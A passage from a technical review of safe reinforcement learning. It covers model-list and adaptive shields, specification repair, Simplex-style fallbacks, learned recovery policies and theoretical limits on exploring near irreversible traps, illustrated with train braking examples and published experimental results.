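Fulton and Platzer partly address this for tasks with distinct stages by restoring the full list at the start of each stage. They tried the method on a simulated car that first crosses a junction with another car in it and then meets a pedestrian, who may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The method requires that every state in which one stage can end is a safe place to start the next.

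### Tests that shorten the list

An agent can drive safely for a long time without learning which model is right. With 400 m of open track, accelerating is safe under all three models, but they all predict the same speed afterwards, so the next reading can't rule any of them out. One second of braking would bring the train to 18.4, 18 or 17.5 m/s, depending on the model, and the next reading would show which one is right.

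The active version of µ-learning looks for such tests. Each model also predicts the next state for a proposed action. At a rate the engineer sets, the algorithm requires a permitted action for which these predictions differ. Unlike JSC, active µ-learning therefore gives the train a reason to test its brakes early.

Testing the brakes ends unnecessary caution sooner, but safety doesn't depend on it. In the earlier example, the train had 140 m left and its brakes had worn to 1.5 m/s². With that value on its list, µ-learning would have prevented the train from accelerating, because the train would then have needed 167.5 m to stop.

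Fulton and Platzer prove that the active version eventually deletes every wrong model with probability 1. They assume that in every state, for every wrong model, some action is safe under all the models and distinguishes the wrong one from the accurate one. This assumption fails for a stationary train, because no action from a standstill reveals the strength of its brakes on the next reading. Its brakes can still be tested once it is moving, but in some tasks no safe action can tell the models apart.

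### Changing a model together with its proof

Someone has to supply the list of models, and proving each one safe by hand is slow. A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and produces a changed model with a new proof. Suppose an engineer wants to allow for a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² in the train's acceleration. The update adds the disturbance to the equations of motion, lowers the guaranteed braking from 2 to 1.8 m/s² wherever the controller or the invariant uses it, and edits the proof script to match. The proof assistant checks the result, so a mistake in the update cannot produce a false certificate.

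Fulton and Platzer's library also contains updates that fill in a measured parameter or replace a worst-case bound with a tighter one. Another update changes a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, so the controller must stay clear of the whole circle. The most ambitious update starts without a model and uses recorded data and a safety requirement to produce linear equations of motion, a controller and a proof.

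In these updates, a model's equations of motion may be learned from data because they are an assumption about the world, but its controller has to be derived by proof from those equations and the safety requirement. If the data were misleading, the controller will be provably safe under equations that don't describe the real world. Rebuilding proofs takes a lot of computation, so engineers would normally do it before the machine starts.

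### A lasting fault in cruise control

The 2018 tests of JSC used only brief jolts, while the 2019 test used a lasting fault. In each of 1,000 training episodes, Fulton and Platzer multiplied the car's relative acceleration by a randomly chosen factor that stayed the same for the whole episode of up to 100 steps. They built the µ-learning list by adding this unknown factor to the original model and filling in possible values.

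µ-learning had 204 fewer crashes than JSC over the 1,000 episodes. Since it never crashed, JSC must have crashed 204 times. µ-learning also earned much more reward in total.

The result confirms that JSC handles a lasting fault badly. It is weaker evidence that the list of models helps, because µ-learning was given the kind of fault in advance and JSC was not. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent that uses a single cautious model, with the worst factor throughout. That agent should also have avoided every crash, so the difference in reward would have shown how much the agent gains by deleting models.

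### Proofs with adjustable bounds

Real brakes can have any strength, so a finite list will usually miss the exact value. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues replace the list with a single proof that contains adjustable bounds. For their train, whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, the invariant is

x + v²/2(θₘᵢₙB − φₘₐₓ) ≤ e

where θₘᵢₙ is the lowest value that θ may still have and φₘₐₓ the highest that φ may have. The engineer has to prove only once that this works for any correct bounds.

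The shield tightens the bounds using noisy readings of the train's acceleration. When the train coasts, u is 0, so the reading is φ plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million risk of error. A single reading of 0.02 then shows that φ is below about 0.50. If 25 readings average 0.02, φ is below about 0.12. The shield estimates θ by comparing readings taken under different commands. If the acceleration changes by 2.9 when the command changes by 3, θ is about 0.97.

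These error rates would be wrong if the agent could choose its evidence after looking at it. An agent that took a hundred readings and kept the most favourable one would nearly always overestimate its brakes. The part of the agent that decides which readings to combine, and how much of the safety budget to allocate to them, therefore has access only to a list of the readings and where the agent took them, not to their values. It also may not use the same reading in two control cycles.

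New knowledge must never narrow what the shield permits. Suppose the current bounds guarantee braking of 1.7 m/s², and the train is moving at 20 m/s with 120 m left. It needs 117.6 m to stop, so it is inside the invariant. If a new estimate lowered the guaranteed braking to 1.6 m/s², the train would need 125 m. It would then be outside the invariant without having moved, and the shield could not certify any action. Feng and colleagues therefore require a proof that tighter bounds never make the invariant stricter, and the shield ignores any new bound that is looser than the old one. Ignoring looser bounds is harmless if the starting bounds are correct, because values already ruled out remain impossible.

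Some unknowns, such as the slope of the track, vary from place to place. A reading then puts bounds on the slope only near where the train took it, and the designer has to supply a maximum rate of change, as in SafeOpt. The bounds loosen as the train moves away, and the proof allows for this in advance.

The four case studies are simulations. One train repeatedly carries goods up and down a hill, and another must learn to handle a new track in every episode. A robot with a lamp must find a bridge over a river at night. In the last case, an aircraft meets an intruder that may or may not be following collision-avoidance rules. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Fixed" means a shield that never updates its bounds.

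| Task | Reward: no shield | Reward: fixed | Reward: adaptive | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train, varied slopes, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train, smooth slopes, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot and river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shield let the agent crash in any of these runs, so the adaptive shield's benefit was higher reward. This was clearest in the river task. With a fixed shield, the robot could never locate the bridge precisely enough to cross, so it lost 0.1 points on each of the episode's 50 steps and scored exactly −5.0. With an adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

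Much as in µ-learning, the aircraft has to choose between two discrete possibilities, but its evidence is unreliable. Each of two signs that the intruder is following the rules has a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which is too high for the risk budget of one in ten million per episode. The two signs are independent, so together they have an error rate of one in a hundred million, and the aircraft may make a gentler manoeuvre once it has seen both. µ-learning has no such calculation, because it deletes a model after a single failed test.

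These agents also need a small risk budget to stay safe. When Feng and colleagues raised it to 10% per episode for the train with the noisy sensor, the train crashed 124 times during training, more often than it had without a shield. The guarantee still held because training lasted at least 4,000 episodes, and a 10% risk in each allows for about 400 crashes.

### Ranges of probabilities

A robot on a slippery floor may end up in different places after the same move, and the exact probability of each outcome may be unknown. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each probability a range and build a shield that is safe for every combination of values in those ranges.

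One approach is to sample every action in every state in a simulator, then use a standard statistical formula to turn the count of each outcome into a range for its probability. If a robot makes a move 100 times without falling, the chance of a fall is between 0 and 3.6% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 moves without a fall, the upper limit drops to 0.37%.

The shield calculates risk as if an opponent always picked the worst values in the ranges. It gives the agent a risk budget for the whole task, say 5%. A move with a worst-case risk of 3.6% uses most of this budget, and if the robot stays upright, about 1.5% is left for the rest of the task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the shield permits stays within the budget if the true probabilities lie in the ranges. Under some further conditions, the shield either permits every policy that is safe in the worst case or excludes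 some with only a small loss of reward.

No number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. A fall with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in 20,000 trials. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume that any possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1%, a few thousand samples would almost certainly reveal every possible outcome.

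In tests on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level wherever there was enough data to build them. For one Pacman task, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield that used single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently fell short of the required safety with small and moderate samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated safety from 15 episodes in each of three runs. A policy that fails 5% of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting through all 45 episodes without a failure, so these tests can expose a bad shield, but a user has to rely on the proof for assurance that the risk is low.

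### Repairing a broken assumption

µ-learning, adaptive bounds and robust shielding all require the designer to describe the possible departures beforehand. In contrast, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, wait until an assumption fails and then rewrite the specification. GR(1) is a restricted logical language in which the designer lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must keep. A program can quickly work out whether the guarantees are achievable under the assumptions and, if they are, build a shield.

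Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification contains two guarantees and two assumptions:

- If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- Two steps of pumping bring high water down.
- High water and methane never occur together.

If they occur together, the pump has to be both on and off, and the shield has no permitted action. A checker then detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to allow what has happened, here by dropping the last one. A second program tests whether the guarantees are still achievable and, if they aren't, produces an example of how the environment could prevent them from being met. The learning program uses such examples to weaken the guarantees until they are achievable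 again, and the system builds a new shield. In the mine, the pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

Letting the pump run in methane would also have repaired the logic. Georgescu and colleagues reject that repair because they assume that pumping in methane is the more dangerous option. A person has to give a repair system this ranking, because the four rules don't imply that an explosion is worse than a flood.

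The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held, then were tested in one where it could fail. The learners' results are averages over ten training runs, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Followed the repaired rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | −672 |
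| Learner, original shield, free choice when the rules conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Learner, shield that repairs itself | 100% | −765 |

The repairing shield reduces the learner's reward only slightly and performs much better than a fixed controller that also follows the rules. But the test measures success by the repaired rules, so an agent that leaves the water high because there is methane counts as successful, even though it would have failed under the original specification.

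The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. In the specification, the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it began to use two as soon as its supply fell to 48. Shields based on the original rate almost always let the submarine run out of oxygen. The repairing shield never did, and its average score was 58.8 points, compared with 75.6 for a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. This difference may be due to chance, because there were only five training runs with each shield and the results varied widely between runs.

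### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the train's list contains braking strengths of 1.6, 2 and 2.5 m/s², but the brakes deliver 1.9. After one second of braking, the speed is 18.1 m/s, which fits none of the models, so µ-learning deletes all three. Its published procedure permits an action if every remaining model permits it. With no models left, every action passes this test, and the train may accelerate no matter how little track it has. As in JSC, the agent can then choose freely, but under µ-learning the restriction never returns.

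An engineer can avoid this failure by giving each model a range, such as 1.5 to 1.8, 1.8 to 2.2 and 2.2 to 3 m/s². Brakes of 1 m/s² would still fall outside every range, leaving no possible models. The agent should then switch to a fallback policy or keep the limits of the most cautious model, for the same reasons as when a single model fails.

An adaptive shield can become more permissive when its starting bound is wrong. Suppose the shield starts with the earlier bounds (θ between 0.9 and 1.1, φ at most 0.1), under which the train needs 152.8 m to accelerate from 20 m/s, but the true values are θ = 0.7 and φ = 0. Readings then show that θ is at most 0.75. The shield adopts this tighter upper bound, which lowers the acceleration it has to allow for. It keeps 0.9 as the lower bound because the readings give a looser one. The required distance falls to 148.3 m, although the train actually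 needs 173.4 m.

By this point, the shield has a lower bound of 0.9 and an upper bound of 0.75 for the same number. That is clear evidence that the starting bounds were wrong, but Feng and colleagues' procedure doesn't check for this contradiction. Comparing the two bounds once per cycle would be enough to trigger a fallback.

Robust shielding has no runtime test of this kind either. The shield comes from samples taken before training, so if the floor becomes wet afterwards, or the simulator never included wet floors, the shield will keep permitting moves based on the old ranges. More samples from the wrong simulator would narrow the ranges and make the shield permit more moves.

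Specification repair can detect a departure that nobody expected, but only if the specification has variables that can express it. If the methane sensor fails, the checker receives ordinary readings and finds no broken assumption. In Seaquest, the designers had already thought of the fault. The printed repair log shows that the specification had a variable for faster oxygen use and an assumption that it would stay false. The repair was still useful, and it removed that assumption and two of the rescue goals.

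### When repair comes too late

Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may no longer hold by the time the checker finds a violation. They prove that the repaired specification is achievable from the current state, but this is possible partly because the repair may weaken the guarantees. If a train no longer has enough track to stop before e, no repair can guarantee that it will. The repair can only provide a weaker guarantee, which in the extreme case is always true and rules nothing out.

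In the mine, the new shield could still keep the pump off at the next step, since high water and methane together do no harm until the pump runs. The submarine also had time, but barely enough. According to the specification, it can be 92 units deep and rises 4 units per step, so surfacing from the bottom takes 23 steps and, at the faster rate, 46 units of oxygen. The faster use began when 48 units remained.

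If it had begun at 40, the original shield would have classified a submarine at the bottom as safe, since at the old rate it needed only 23 units to surface. The submarine would have run out of oxygen 12 units below the surface, however quickly the system repaired its specification. A µ-learning agent with both rates on its list would have turned back earlier, but it would also have left some divers behind on every trip where the oxygen lasted normally.

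Repair also takes time, and a real train, unlike a simulated one, can't be paused while it happens. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the search for a new specification can become a bottleneck when the specification is large or repairs are frequent. A train moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m for every second the search takes, unless it brakes while it waits.

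## How can an agent get back after leaving the modelled region?

Braking is an obvious choice for a train waiting for a new specification, but a drone or a walking robot needs a controller that can bring it back to states where its safety model, or at least its experience, still applies. An engineer can define this controller in advance, use an existing one that does the task safely but badly, or train a new one. In each case, the agent will use the controller in situations for which it may not have been verified.

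### Controllers fixed in advance

The usual design for a fixed fallback is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software safely during operation. The high-performance controller can also be a learner, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex for this purpose. The aim is to let the learner act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold, without having to verify the learner.

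The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still in that controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it will bring the system back to its target. For a train whose safe controller brakes fully, these are the states that satisfy the invariant. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the part of the region of attraction an engineer can certify limits the learner's freedom. They give a mobile robot several safe controllers, build a region for the current context, and switch between the controllers to make recovery easier.

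*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets the learner leave the certified region if it can first show a way back. At every step, the learner proposes a sequence of future actions, and the system simulates them. If the sequence ends inside the region without breaking a rule, the system carries out the first action and stores the rest. If the learner fails to produce a new valid sequence at the next step, the system follows the stored one back to the region and then uses the safe controller permanently.

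Suppose an engineer has certified a train's safe controller only for speeds up to 20 m/s. The train is moving at 20 m/s with plenty of track ahead, and the learner proposes to accelerate for a second and then brake for a second. The safety model predicts speeds of 21 and then 19 m/s, so the plan ends inside the certified region and the train may accelerate. If the learner then has no acceptable plan at 21 m/s, the train can still use the stored second of braking. However, the stored plan may not bring the train back into the region if the brakes no longer behave as modelled.

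### What the fallback theorems assume

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about fallbacks. Both require every action of the fallback to pass the controller monitor, so the fallback can take only known-safe actions, which rules out an untested emergency brake. Their definition of a fallback doesn't guarantee that it has an action in every state, so an engineer has to check that separately.

One theorem covers the case where the current state satisfies the invariant but the learner proposes an action that the controller monitor rejects. The fallback can replace that action before it takes effect, and if the motion then follows the model, the next state also satisfies the invariant.

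The other theorem covers a physical departure from the model. Suppose one transition fits the model and ends in state μ, but the next, from μ to ν, does not. Under the theorem, the fallback would preserve the invariant if it acted from μ and the motion followed the model. But the model monitor can't detect the departure until the machine is in ν, and Mitsch and Platzer stress that a physical system can't go back in time and try something else.

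Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with exactly 100 m left. It brakes, but greasy rails halve the braking force for one second. It is then moving at 19 m/s with 80.5 m left, but needs 90.25 m to stop. Even if the rails are dry from there on and the fallback brakes fully, the train passes e at about 6 m/s. The theorem still holds, because it describes what would have happened if braking from 100 m had worked as modelled. The fallback couldn't have helped by acting earlier, since the train was already braking.

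To get a guarantee that starts from ν, the engineer must ensure that ν still satisfies the invariant and that the fallback works under the conditions there. An extra 9.75 m of track would have covered the one bad second. If the brakes might stay at half strength, the fallback needs 200 m to stop the train from 20 m/s, so the learner has to give up control twice as far from e. A fallback that relies on weaker assumptions is more likely to work after a departure, but it leaves the learner less room.

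### A teacher for unfamiliar states

In García and Fernández's method, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), the agent experiments only in familiar states, which is the reverse of JSC's rule. The method starts with a baseline policy that does the task safely but poorly, and works in two stages.

The agent first learns to copy the baseline. It stores cases, each with a state, an action and an estimated return from that state. A state counts as known if it lies within distance θ of a stored case. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states while the baseline is in control. In a known state, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. In an unknown state, the baseline acts, and the agent stores the baseline's action.

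This selective storage saves memory and can also make the agent safer. In a helicopter simulation, an agent that stored all 600,000 cases from 100 episodes of the baseline's flying crashed continually when it tried to copy them. With selective storage and a limit of 49,735 cases, an agent copying the baseline flew safely.

In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the baseline:

1. In a known state, take the action of the nearest case plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
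2. In an unknown state, let the baseline act until the agent is back in a known state.
3. After the episode, learn from it only if its total reward was no more than 5% below the best so far.
4. If so, replace a stored action with the noisy one wherever r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive, and add the unknown states as new cases.

Here V is the estimated return, so a positive result means the noisy action did better than expected. The known region changes as the agent learns, because the agent adds new cases and drops its least-used cases when its memory is full.

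García and Fernández tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle into a garage. The baseline took a longer route around the obstacle and earned 4.75 points per trial. With the noise level σ at 0.0009, the agent never hit anything in 500 trials but improved only slightly. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged about 6.1 points, but it collided in about 79 of the 500 trials. At ten times that noise level, it collided more often and earned less.

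In another of their four test tasks, a helicopter with 12 state variables and four controls had to hover in wind. The baseline scored about −78,000 per episode, where values closer to zero are better. With σ at 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes without a crash. This is less than half the baseline's loss and the paper's best evidence that an agent can improve safely in this way, although García and Fernández call the performance weak. With σ at 0.009, the average was about −15,000, with some crashes. The method that had won a 2009 competition on this task reached about −14,000 but crashed far more often.

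Distance from stored cases therefore triggers recovery, and the baseline supplies the data. Whether failures occur during training depends mostly on σ. García and Fernández recommend starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. That is acceptable in a simulator, but an engineer working with a real helicopter would have to crash it to find the limit.

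The method also assumes that the baseline is safer than random exploration in unknown states and can bring the agent back to known ones. In one parking experiment, García and Fernández changed the environment by tripling the random error in the steering, and set σ to zero so that the agent added no noise of its own. The car kept hitting the wall, although the same stored cases had led to no collisions before the change. The baseline still took over in unknown states, but this did not prevent the collisions.

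SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), is a recent related method. It also starts from an existing policy, which can be trained on previously recorded data. On a real race car, SOOPER improved performance while keeping to its safety constraint throughout learning. Experiments on how pessimistic the agent should be show that more pessimism makes it more reliably safe but limits exploration.

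### Recovery policies that learn

If no suitable baseline exists, the agent can learn to recover. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential early methods. Leave No Trace (2018) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The agent aborts the task when the reset policy's own value estimate indicates that the agent could not get back from the next state. This method needs no separate recovery data, but the agent relies on the reset policy while that policy is still learning. Recovery RL (2021) adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation. A recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk crosses a threshold.

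Other methods respond to unfamiliar input even when nothing predicts an accident. *InFeR* (2025) describes a robot that navigates by camera and marks the parts of each image that don't resemble its training data. If it detects an unfamiliar situation, it backtracks through states it knows to be safe or turns away from the unfamiliar part of the scene. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks a person for help. Backtracking works only if the robot can retrace its path, which the skier in the valley can't do even though she knows which way she came.

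Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, point out that the word "recovery" can mislead, since many of these methods prevent failures rather than respond to them. They reserve the term for adapting after something has gone wrong, such as damage to the robot. Their method, FARL, is also preventive. A learned world model predicts the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk of failure is too high. Both are trained beforehand and stay fixed while the task policy learns.

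FARL needs examples of the task, of escapes from near-failures and of failures. For the tests on a real robot arm, human operators supplied all three by remote control, which included deliberately steering the arm into failures. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The arm then learned tasks such as pushing a fragile object past a wall. FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learner without recovery.

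Failures were still common in simulation. During a million training steps, between 879 and 3,393 episodes contained a failure, depending on the task. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's, failures rose in all four tasks, including by 92% in a football task where the ball kept rolling. In a task with a vase in the way, the increase was small compared with the variation between runs.

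Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that replacing risky actions improves learning. Their argument assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in any state. That may be reasonable close to the demonstrations, but outside the modelled region someone would need to establish it.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address a related weakness of safety critics, which may give a confident estimate in a situation they know nothing about. Their critic outputs an estimated risk together with three numbers, ν, α and β, that describe the evidence behind it. Its uncertainty is

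β / (ν(α − 1))

The uncertainty falls as the strength of the evidence, ν, rises. With β = 1 and α = 3, it is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. In the test on a real robot, the recovery policy took over if the uncertainty reached 0.45 or the estimated risk reached 0.65, so an action with a low estimated risk could still trigger recovery if little evidence supported the estimate.

The robot had to plug in a USB connector without touching parts of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on 200 remote-controlled escapes from near-failures, then ran each method in three sessions of three hours. The table shows averages per session, with success measured after training.

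| Trigger for recovery | Unsafe events during training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic's risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI critic, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Since the methods with recovery used the same recovery policy, the last two rows are good evidence that the uncertainty test helps. But the test didn't make training safe, and Shithil and Liu don't claim to guarantee safety. When they added distracting objects and moved the cables, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82% under familiar conditions. The system also doesn't check the recovery action before using it. The recovery policy learned to minimise the same critic's estimated risk, so when it takes over because that estimate is unreliable, it may have no better information about what to do.

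### How interventions distort learning

A recovery policy can also distort the task policy's training. Many learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO, try out a policy and then make actions more likely if they led to a high return. The calculation assumes that the task policy chose those actions, not the recovery policy.

Suppose the train's learner would brake with probability 0.1 at some point and accelerate with probability 0.9, and both choices would earn a return of 1. In a simple version of the calculation, each braking action pushes the learner's preference towards braking by 0.9, and each accelerating action pushes it towards accelerating by 0.1. The pushes cancel on average, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, which is correct because neither action is better. If a recovery policy takes over at this point and always brakes, every action wrongly pushes the learner towards braking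 by 0.9. If the return were −1, every action would wrongly push it away from braking.

Recovery RL records the action that the learner proposed instead of the one that the recovery policy took. Daneshmand and colleagues consider this acceptable for Recovery RL's original algorithm, which is of a different type from PPO. In PPO, if the learner proposed accelerating and the recovery policy braked, accelerating would be credited with the results of braking. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each action by its probability under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. But if a recovery controller always applies one exact force out of a continuous range, it has no probability density to divide by.

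SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues' method, leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update. The designer chooses a region around a normal state, such as standing upright. The recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves it. The direction in which to change the learner's policy π is then the average of

(return) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum covers only the steps inside the region. This works because the probability of a whole episode is a product of the environment's responses, the learner's choices and the recovery policy's choices. Only the learner's choices depend on the numbers being adjusted, so the other factors disappear when the derivative is taken. The return still covers the whole episode. If a recovery ends in a fall, the learner's earlier actions therefore get less credit.

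The formula is exact for the return of the learner and recovery policy together, but it does not measure how well the learner would do alone. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between the two, but the bound is useful only if the learner alone would rarely leave the region. With γ = 0.99, the learner would have to be outside less than 1% of the time. The full PPO update also contains approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

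When a recovery succeeds, SafeExplorer also bases the value of the state where recovery began on the value of the state where the learner regained control, discounted for the delay. It trains the learner to imitate recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries. The region grows during training, so the learner has to manage more situations alone.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested it in simulation on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot called Ant and the Unitree Go1 robot dog. They compared it with ordinary PPO, PPO using Recovery RL's way of recording actions, and two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that penalise falls but have no recovery policy. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

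| Method | Falls: HalfCheetah | Falls: Ant | Falls: Go1 | Reward: Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's rule | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO fell 255, 43 and 21 times as often as SafeExplorer. SafeExplorer's advantage over the constrained methods was less consistent. It fell about as often as they did on HalfCheetah, and CPO matched its number of falls on Ant, though with less than half the reward. SafeExplorer clearly had the fewest falls only on Go1.

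The corrected formula alone does not explain these results. On HalfCheetah, a version with the correction but without the other two changes earned the lowest reward of any variant. On Ant, selective imitation accounted for most of the improvement. SafeExplorer reached a fixed reward target in all ten runs, while no variant without selective imitation reached it in more than two. The Ant learner also became much less dependent on recovery. With the recovery policy switched off after training, it still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell far less often than any alternative Daneshmand and colleagues report for this test. The Go1 learner still needed recovery in about 5% of its steps.

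### When the recovery policy is the weak point

A poor recovery policy can also make training more dangerous. In Ant, PPO with Recovery RL's rule fell more often than PPO with no recovery. When Daneshmand and colleagues ran the recovery policies from states that a trained policy had reached, Ant's completed only 70 to 91% of its attempts, compared with 97 to 100% for the other two robots. They describe a vicious circle in which the learner keeps entering states it can't handle, recovery keeps failing, and the learner never learns to avoid those states. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task.

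SafeExplorer's recovery policies were trained in the simulator, where the robots fell many times while learning to stand up and steady themselves. When Daneshmand and colleagues count all those falls against a single training run, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 255 to 21 times on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. For Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls before the task training began. Reusing the recovery policy for several tasks would lower the number of falls per task, but training the first policy on a physical robot would still involve real falls.

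Policies that are competent at a task still need this training. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests robot policies from normal starting positions and from the middle of an attempt that has gone off course. On the LIBERO manipulation tasks, all six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starts, but none succeeded more than 64% of the time after a deviation. The goal and instructions were the same, so the policies had trouble with the unusual positions of the robot and objects.

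Returning to a familiar state also doesn't correct a model that has become wrong. Suppose the train's brakes have worn to half strength and a recovery policy slows it from 20 to 10 m/s. That speed is familiar, so PI-SRL's distance test would return control to the learner. From experience, the learner starts braking 30 m before e, which used to leave 5 m to spare. The train now needs 50 m to stop, so it passes e at more than 6 m/s. Before handing back control, the system should also check that recent braking matched the model. If the brakes stay worn, the train cannot return to the modelled region by changing its speed or position, so it should aim to stop and wait for repairs.

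Sometimes no controller can help, as with the earlier train that had 90 m left at 20 m/s. Li and colleagues count breaking an object or knocking it out of reach as failures that require a person to intervene, because the robot can't undo them.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before task training begins, and rejecting one that fails too often. This test would have identified the Walker2D policies as unsuitable. But it has to include states the robot may need to recover from, and putting a real robot in those states risks the falls the recovery policy is meant to prevent.

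## What cannot be learned without risking an irreversible step?

An agent can learn some facts about its environment only by taking an action it can't undo. For example, a robot may have to risk falling to find out whether it can recover. A better algorithm can't always avoid this risk, because the agent may have no safe way to get the information.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of an agent with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b takes the agent to a second state, a trap, where it never earns any reward again. An agent's regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earns. Once the agent is in the trap, its regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does.

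Now suppose the two actions might be swapped. The agent cannot find out beforehand which world it is in, so its first step is a guess. Over 1,000 steps, any rule it follows has an expected regret of about 500 or more in at least one of the two worlds.

Random exploration makes this worse because, as Kosoy points out, algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. These algorithms still have performance guarantees because the theory either assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake or compares it only with the best policy from its current state. Under the second approach, an agent in a trap counts as performing perfectly, since no other policy would do better from there.

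### Why trying everything ends badly

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still obtainable from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous.

Suppose such an agent has pushed a button four times without benefit and never pushes it again. In another possible environment, everything is the same up to the fifth push, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it never makes the fifth push in the second one either and always falls short of the optimum. To keep its guarantee, it has to push a fifth time, then a sixth for the same reason, and so on without end. This argument applies to any sequence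 of actions in any situation that keeps recurring, as long as the real environment doesn't already offer near-maximal reward forever.

If each attempt at something has a 0.1% chance of destroying an agent, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts and no chance of surviving infinitely many. By the theorem, then, the agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or eventually stop getting recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could hardly lose every such opportunity without losing many other abilities too. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had such an opportunity. It also seems too strong for a machine whose engineers have only locked away the one dangerous tool.

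The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world. It gives no timescale, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will come to harm during its working life.

An agent can give up this goal and stop exploring when the risk or the loss of reward seems too high. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that can always earn half a point per step. A second action earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 point per step from then on, or it may never earn anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that it will ever earn points is down to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again, even if the second action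 would have started earning points at step 200.

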